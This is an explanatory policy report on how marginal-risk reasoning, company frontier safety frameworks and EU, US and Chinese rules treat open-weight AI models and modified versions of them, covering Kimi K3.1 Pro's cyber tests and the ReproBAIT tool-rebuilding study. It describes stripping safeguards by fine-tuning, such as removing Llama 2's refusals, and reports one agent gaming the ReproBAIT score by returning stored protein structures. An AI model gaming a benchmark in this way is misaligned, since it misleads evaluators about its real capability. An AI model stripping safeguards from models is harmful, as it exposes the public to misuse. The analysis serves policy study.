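If each open release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can rise without limit. Suppose the best open model scores 40 out of 100 on a proxy test, web search alone scores 20, and experts agree that a model scoring 60 or more would be dangerous. Each new release adds 3 points, and developers accept any gain below 5 points.

| Release (invented figures) | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over web search |
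|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the start | 40 | – | 20 |
| First new release | 43 | 3 | 23 |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 35 |
| Sixth | 58 | 3 | 38 |
| Seventh | 61 | 3 | 41 |

The seventh release crosses the danger line, yet it passes the developers' test as easily as the first did. No developer has added more than 3 points, so none can reasonably be blamed for all 21. Real tests make this worse because their margins of error are often several points wide, so each of the seven developers could truthfully report no significant difference from existing models.

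This is a strong objection to the usual practice, but not quite to the idea of marginal risk, because the formula subtracts harm rather than test scores. If harm jumps at a score of 60, the seventh release has a large marginal risk, and a good enough estimate would reveal it. But nobody knows where the jump is, and a rise from 58 to 61 looks just like a rise from 40 to 43. If harm grows smoothly instead, every estimate could be correct and every release tolerable by itself, while the seven together add more risk than people would have accepted all at once.

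The obvious remedy is to check the total as well as each addition. Wallace and colleagues, who warned that small steps could add up, therefore compared gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's "High" threshold as well as with other models. Tse and colleagues also favour fixed limits, and argue that developers should set warning levels more conservatively for open models because they can't add protections after release. In the example, a warning level of 55 would stop the process at the fifth release, before anyone reached the danger line.

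Another possibility is to freeze the baseline, so that developers compare every model with the best one available at the start. If the allowance was 10 points, the fourth release would fail because the total gain would be 12. Its developer could fairly complain that it added no more than each of the first three did. But any limit on a total has this effect on whoever arrives last, and the alternative is to have no limit on the total.

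The danger line can also move, because banks and software companies improve their defences. A model that could do great damage this year may be much less useful to criminals in three years. A slow rise in capability gives defenders time to adapt. That is a reasonable argument for releasing models gradually, but it depends entirely on the speed. Seven releases over five years might be manageable, but many hospitals and small firms probably couldn't keep up with seven in one year.

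### "Someone else will release it anyway"

The developer of the seventh model can also reply that if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding this one gives up its benefits without preventing any harm. The reply is logically sound, because the right comparison is with what would happen without the release, including what other developers would do. But it depends on a prediction about those developers, and that prediction needs evidence.

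Suppose misuse of the model would cost £1 million a month until defenders finish their repairs a year from now. If a rival releases an equivalent model on the same day, withholding this one saves nothing. If the rival takes four months, withholding saves £4 million of the £12 million. If the rival is equally likely to release after four months or never, the expected saving is £8 million (half of £4 million plus half of £12 million). Withholding the model therefore changes nothing only in the first case. These savings assume that defenders are working to a fixed date. If they would start their repairs only after a model came out, a delay would mostly postpone the harm.

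The cybersecurity record suggests that an open developer seldom leads for long. K3 overtook GLM-5.2 after about a month, and by October at least two open models were far ahead of K3 on Moonshot's own test. So the reply is fairly convincing for a developer whose model only matches what others have. It is much weaker for a developer in the lead, and worthless for a company with a closed model that no open developer can equal.

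The marginal risk comparison also has a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose three developers each have a model scoring 61. Each justifies releasing its model by saying the other two will release theirs, and each is right. Together, they could have prevented the danger by holding back. One developer's choice can also affect the others', because every release becomes part of the comparison that the next developer uses to defend its own.

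### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It is one of the few developers to have stated a rule of this kind and published figures with it. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training and promises the weights by 4 November.

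Despite the word "absolute", this is a relative standard. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot justified the release by saying the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Such a rule sets no upper limit, because the level that Moonshot may release rises whenever closed developers improve their models.

Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both for the release and kept the ordinary coding work. It then ran an internal test in which models had up to three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained with the security material and exercises solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved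 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for an open rival, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

| K3.1 Pro (81.0%) compared with | Score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | +47.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | −4.7 |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | −9.5 |

All three differences are real, and each could support a different headline. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved its score from just above that of DeepSeek's model to just below, so Moonshot could say that it had not raised the capability of the models people could download. But the score was still more than double that of Moonshot's own model from three months earlier, a far larger jump than the 3-point steps that give defenders a chance to keep up.

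The comparison with an uncut version is still valuable, though OpenAI never made one for gpt-oss-120b. In Moonshot's figures, about 48 of the 57 points that separate K3 from the uncut version remained after the security material was removed, so ordinary training in coding seems to have supplied most of the gain. This limits what filtering can achieve in this field, because a developer can't remove coding without ruining the product.

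It also complicates the evidence from gpt-oss-120b, where extra cybersecurity training brought almost no improvement. K3's weights were already public, and further training produced a model that could solve 81% of these tasks. Moonshot has far more money and expertise than most attackers, and used much more training than OpenAI's researchers did. Still, the example suggests that a very well-resourced group can make a published model much more capable than its scores on release indicate.

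Maier, Constantin and AsiaOne don't mention any test of whether fine-tuning would restore the lost skill. Moonshot made its cuts in later stages of training, so K3's weights presumably kept whatever it had already learned about security. Experiments with smaller models have shown that retraining can be cheap where the missing data is easy to find, and there is plenty of public writing about software flaws. An attacker might not bother, since Moonshot's figures suggest they would recover at most 9.5 points.

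AISI has since tested the released model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) found it about equal to Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model got through a network designed to have no known weaknesses, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so AISI did not need to modify it.

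These results fit Moonshot's statement that the best closed models were still ahead, but that statement guarantees little about how capable open models are. K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, much the same delay as in July. It was far more capable than what people could download in July, because closed models had improved so much in the spring. The six to twelve months that Casper and colleagues cited as the general lag now overstates the delay in cybersecurity, and AISI expects open models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

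### Rebuilding what a developer withholds

A developer that withholds a model, or publishes only a description of it, assumes that others can't easily make their own. That assumption is still reasonable for the largest language models, given what they cost to train, but it may no longer be for small specialised tools. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological design tools from published descriptions.

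The researchers chose three tools with legitimate uses in research. One designs drug-like molecules, and its makers have never released the code. ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence of amino acids to fit a given protein shape, and RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, generates new protein shapes. Each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, and had 12 hours on one graphics processor with no internet access. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on a single measure of performance, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

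All four agents rebuilt the tested function of the unreleased molecule tool, with average scores between 99% and 102%. On ProteinMPNN, with the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5%, Kimi K3 92%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5% and Qwen3.8 about 77%. A score above 100% means only that the agent concentrated on the one measure that counted, not that it built a better tool. No agent clearly succeeded with RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got high marks by returning known protein structures from a stored list, which was not the task. The original developers' training code also failed under the same limits, so 12 hours may have been too short.

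An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average. Agents given only the abstract averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN, compared with 92.2% for those given the whole paper, so withholding the details made little difference. Some of that success may come from memorization, since ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years and the researchers found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts. They found such signs in only three of the 24 attempts at the unreleased tool, so the result on that tool is more worrying for a developer who relies on secrecy.

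Two of the four agents, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, were open-weight models. Claude Fable 5 refused the task when the researchers tried to include it, but someone refused by a closed agent could use an open one. An open release can therefore weaken the protection around a tool that its developers never published. None of the usual comparisons would show this, because they measure what a model can do directly, not what it can help someone build.

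The researchers tested only one function of each tool, and only on a computer, so a molecule they counted as valid may do nothing in a living body. Most importantly, they gave the agents the training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code doesn't by itself secure control over what a tool can do, and suggest looking at control over data instead. If a tool is small and its data is public, someone could now make a copy for the price of a meal even without the release, so withholding the tool achieves little. If the data is private, or training takes millions of dollars, withholding still delays copies.

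## How company rules and laws treat modified models

Moonshot set its own standard for releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. The largest American developers do the same in published frameworks that describe when a model is too dangerous to release without protection. Governments have also started to add laws. The rules differ on what they compare a model with, whether anyone has to test a modified version, and who is responsible for a modification.

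### What the companies compare a model with

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning people couldn't cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI. For its "High" level in biology, it compares what novices can do with a model to what they could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This baseline predates ChatGPT and doesn't rise when somebody releases a new model.

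Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, April 2026) also covers only net new harms, and compares them with what people could do without general-purpose AI. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If a new model helped novices a lot, but no more than older open models do, it would look dangerous by the first comparison and harmless by the second.

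Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures misuse against a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later baseline, the best AI models of 2023, for its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would have needed with only the 2023 models.

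All four companies therefore use a roughly fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. If they consider rivals, they mostly do so later, when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs.

### When a rival is less careful

Under the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High level or above without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

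Google DeepMind says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, the marginal risk from its own release "is likely low", and the company can take this into account when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also relax the recommended security for a model's weights if similar models have weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. It doesn't promise to announce such a decision. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

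According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic previously promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry standard by itself. It still promises to report the absolute risk from its models, even where its own contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

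Meta, by contrast, broadened the wording of its test. Under its earlier framework, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In the 2026 version, it is whether the model would "substantially contribute to" one. If two models could each coach a novice through the same attack, neither uniquely enables it, because the novice could use the other, but both contribute substantially. The new test therefore covers models that the old one would have excluded. Meta also softened the consequence of a "high" rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The "uniquely enable" wording remains in one of the routes to the "critical" level.

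Anthropic makes the best argument for taking rivals into account. If one careful company stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. A closed model's refusals are an example, since they annoy honest users and protect nobody if an equally capable model that never refuses is free to download.

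The objection is that such clauses can drive the ratchet described earlier, with safeguards falling instead of capabilities rising. OpenAI's conditions partly answer this. If two companies each had to stay more protective than the other, neither could undercut the other. But the requirement to stay more protective is weak when the other developer has almost no safeguards. Suppose a rival's model refuses 5% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's refuses 95%. OpenAI could let its refusal rate fall to 10% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

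Open-weight models are the most likely to trigger these clauses because their safeguards are so easy to remove. An open release can therefore affect safety at companies that never publish weights, by giving them a reason to relax their own safeguards. The marginal risk formula would count any resulting harm as part of the risk with the release, but developers don't test for it.

Anthropic has committed to a stricter standard if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model. It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay the model as needed. This follows from the logic of marginal risk, because the company could not argue that a rival's model already poses similar risk.

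### Which version the companies promise to test

Meta makes the clearest promise about fine-tuning. When it considers an open release, it will train the model in the relevant dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities, and it will assume that an adversary can continue the training. Testing a domain-trained version goes further than Thinking Machines went with Inkling. Meta's promised full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open should show whether the company followed this rule.

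OpenAI says its tests should use a version of the model that almost never refuses and match the access that users will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what others may later achieve. The tests of gpt-oss-120b followed this approach.

In describing its tests, Google DeepMind mentions added software tools, extra computing at the time of use and "other augmentations", but not fine-tuning. It recognises elsewhere that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards. Anthropic's policy treats modification mainly as something a thief or disloyal employee might do to a closed model.

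| Company | Baseline for danger | Fine-tuning before an open release | If rivals have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Tools of 2021 | Yes | May lower its own, under published conditions |
| Meta (2026) | No general-purpose AI, though uplift studies allow existing models | Yes, including training in the dangerous field | No specific clause |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | No generative AI | Not specified | May count its added risk as low |
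| Anthropic (2026) | Best models of 2023, for new weapons | Policy concerns stolen or altered weights | May proceed, with disclosure and sometimes board approval |

OpenAI's framework also comes close to limiting how capable an open model can be, although it doesn't say so explicitly. A model at the High level needs safeguards against malicious users before release. OpenAI lists three ways to show that they work: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches abusers, or only trustworthy people get access. None of these still works once the weights are public. OpenAI could therefore hardly release a High model with open weights unless it used its marginal risk clause, and even then it would have to show that its removable safeguards were better than the rival's.

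That ceiling may change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

None of the four frameworks establishes who is responsible when an outsider modifies a published model. Under the section on modifications in Meta's framework, a model stays in the same risk category after minor fine-tuning, with at least equivalent protections. A company can apply that rule to its own later versions, but only a law can make people who download the model keep the protections.

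### European Union: a third of the original computing

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that existing rules are poorly suited to open models whose safeguards people can remove. The EU's AI Act does at least address modification. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and its provision on fines for their developers has applied since August 2026.

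Under the Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it and places it on the market. All providers must have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also write technical documentation, but the Act exempts free and open-source models from this unless they pose "systemic risk". It defines systemic-risk models partly as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

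The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, though the Act still applies to it. Under the code, companies should test what a model can do using methods that match those of realistic attackers, including fine-tuning. Safeguards should also withstand attempts to fine-tune them away, given how the company releases the model. A developer of open weights who follows the code therefore has to test modified versions as well as the released one.

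The code also allows comparisons with other models, but on different terms from the company clauses. A developer can do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has passed a full assessment. Google DeepMind's clause instead uses a comparison with a model that has few protections, which doesn't show that either is safe. The code does follow marginal risk reasoning on theft. A company needn't meet its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one people can already download, presumably because few people would try to steal it.

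Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, and include documenting the new training data. The Commission describes the one-third threshold as indicative, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

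Harmful fine-tuning can fall far below this threshold. For the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, a third of the original training would be about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times the number used in the longest attempts to restore the missing knowledge. The developers who removed Llama 2's refusals for $200 could have spent 5,000 to 10,000 times as much before becoming providers.

A third of the training compute for gpt-oss-120b is 700,000 processor hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a seven-figure budget, might barely exceed that threshold, but hardly anyone else would.

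The threshold makes more sense as a way to limit paperwork. Without one, a biscuit factory that had trained a model on its fault reports would have to produce regulatory documents, and so would thousands of hobbyists. A share of the original computing is a fair measure of how much of a model the modifier made, but a poor measure of how dangerous the result is, because removing refusals, the change that needs the least computing, can matter most.

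In practice, the original developer of a systemic-risk model has to anticipate harmful modification, while the person who carries it out usually has no duties as a provider. That person can still be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law for fraud or for preparing an attack.

### United States: state law, federal review and Chinese models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address this law and the EU code. It overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework but is a separate document. Anthropic also addresses the California law in a separate document, so the state can't necessarily enforce a promise in a company's best-known policy.

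The California law has its own marginal risk test. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But it excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is the law's term for a large general-purpose model. The baseline is therefore close to what someone could find with a search engine. A developer can't excuse dangerous output by pointing out that an earlier open model or a rival's model also produces it.

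The exclusion covers information, so it seems to offer a weaker defence when a model coaches someone through a problem or carries out an attack itself. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, which leaves out nearly everyone who might fine-tune one to cause harm.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 introduced a federal review of models before release. This suits open-weight models better than NTIA's approach of waiting for evidence, but reviewers would have to test modified versions as well as the released one. They also have little power over developers in China, who publish many of the most capable open models.

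In a report dated 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees call American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk, and give Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The Record described the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs' recommendations, which have no legal force, are to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American alternatives.

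A rule of this kind would depend on where a model came from, not on how much harm it adds. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a Chinese model still counts as Chinese after an American company has fine-tuned it heavily on its own data. If it does, the rule would cover many products, because so many derived models start from Qwen. If it doesn't, companies could escape the rule with a little extra training, so lawmakers would need a threshold like the EU's. Keeping Chinese models out of government contracts also wouldn't stop criminals from downloading them.

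### China's draft export controls

China's export controls of October 2026 are only a draft. Export law is awkward to apply to open weights, because posting a file on a public site makes it available in every country at once. A control on weights must either treat publication as an export, which would in effect require a licence for open release, or exempt publication and cover only private transfers.

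In January 2025, the United States issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of advanced AI models. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best open model, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the controls. In May 2025, the government announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

If China restricted publication, the supply of new open models would fall sharply, which would greatly weaken the argument that someone else will release an equivalent anyway. The weights of K3.1 Pro and its predecessors would remain in circulation, along with every modified version of them.

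### Making the modification itself a crime

Some proposals would hold the modifier responsible by making malicious fine-tuning itself an offence. Current law mostly punishes how people use a model. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of a real person without consent, including AI-made ones, but not to train a model that produces them.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025, would criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to create sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors wouldn't need to find any images. Such a law is easiest to justify here because a model adapted for that purpose has no legitimate use.

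A general offence would be much harder to define. If it covered removing refusals, it would catch security teams testing their own networks, researchers who study abuse, and many of the people who made the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face. Requiring proof of intent to cause serious harm would spare them but add little to existing laws on attempted crimes and conspiracy. The offence would also need an exemption for safety testing, such as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, which the company itself called "malicious fine-tuning". The British government ran into this problem with its narrower offence, and in November 2025 it proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce abuse images.

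Unlike a computing threshold, an offence would apply to a $50 modification as readily as to one costing millions. It would also give hosting sites a clear reason to remove a model and let prosecutors act before anyone was hurt. It would probably deter people who share such models under their own names. But someone who fine-tunes a model at home and tells nobody would be very hard to catch, and a group planning a biological attack already faces far heavier penalties than any a fine-tuning law would add.
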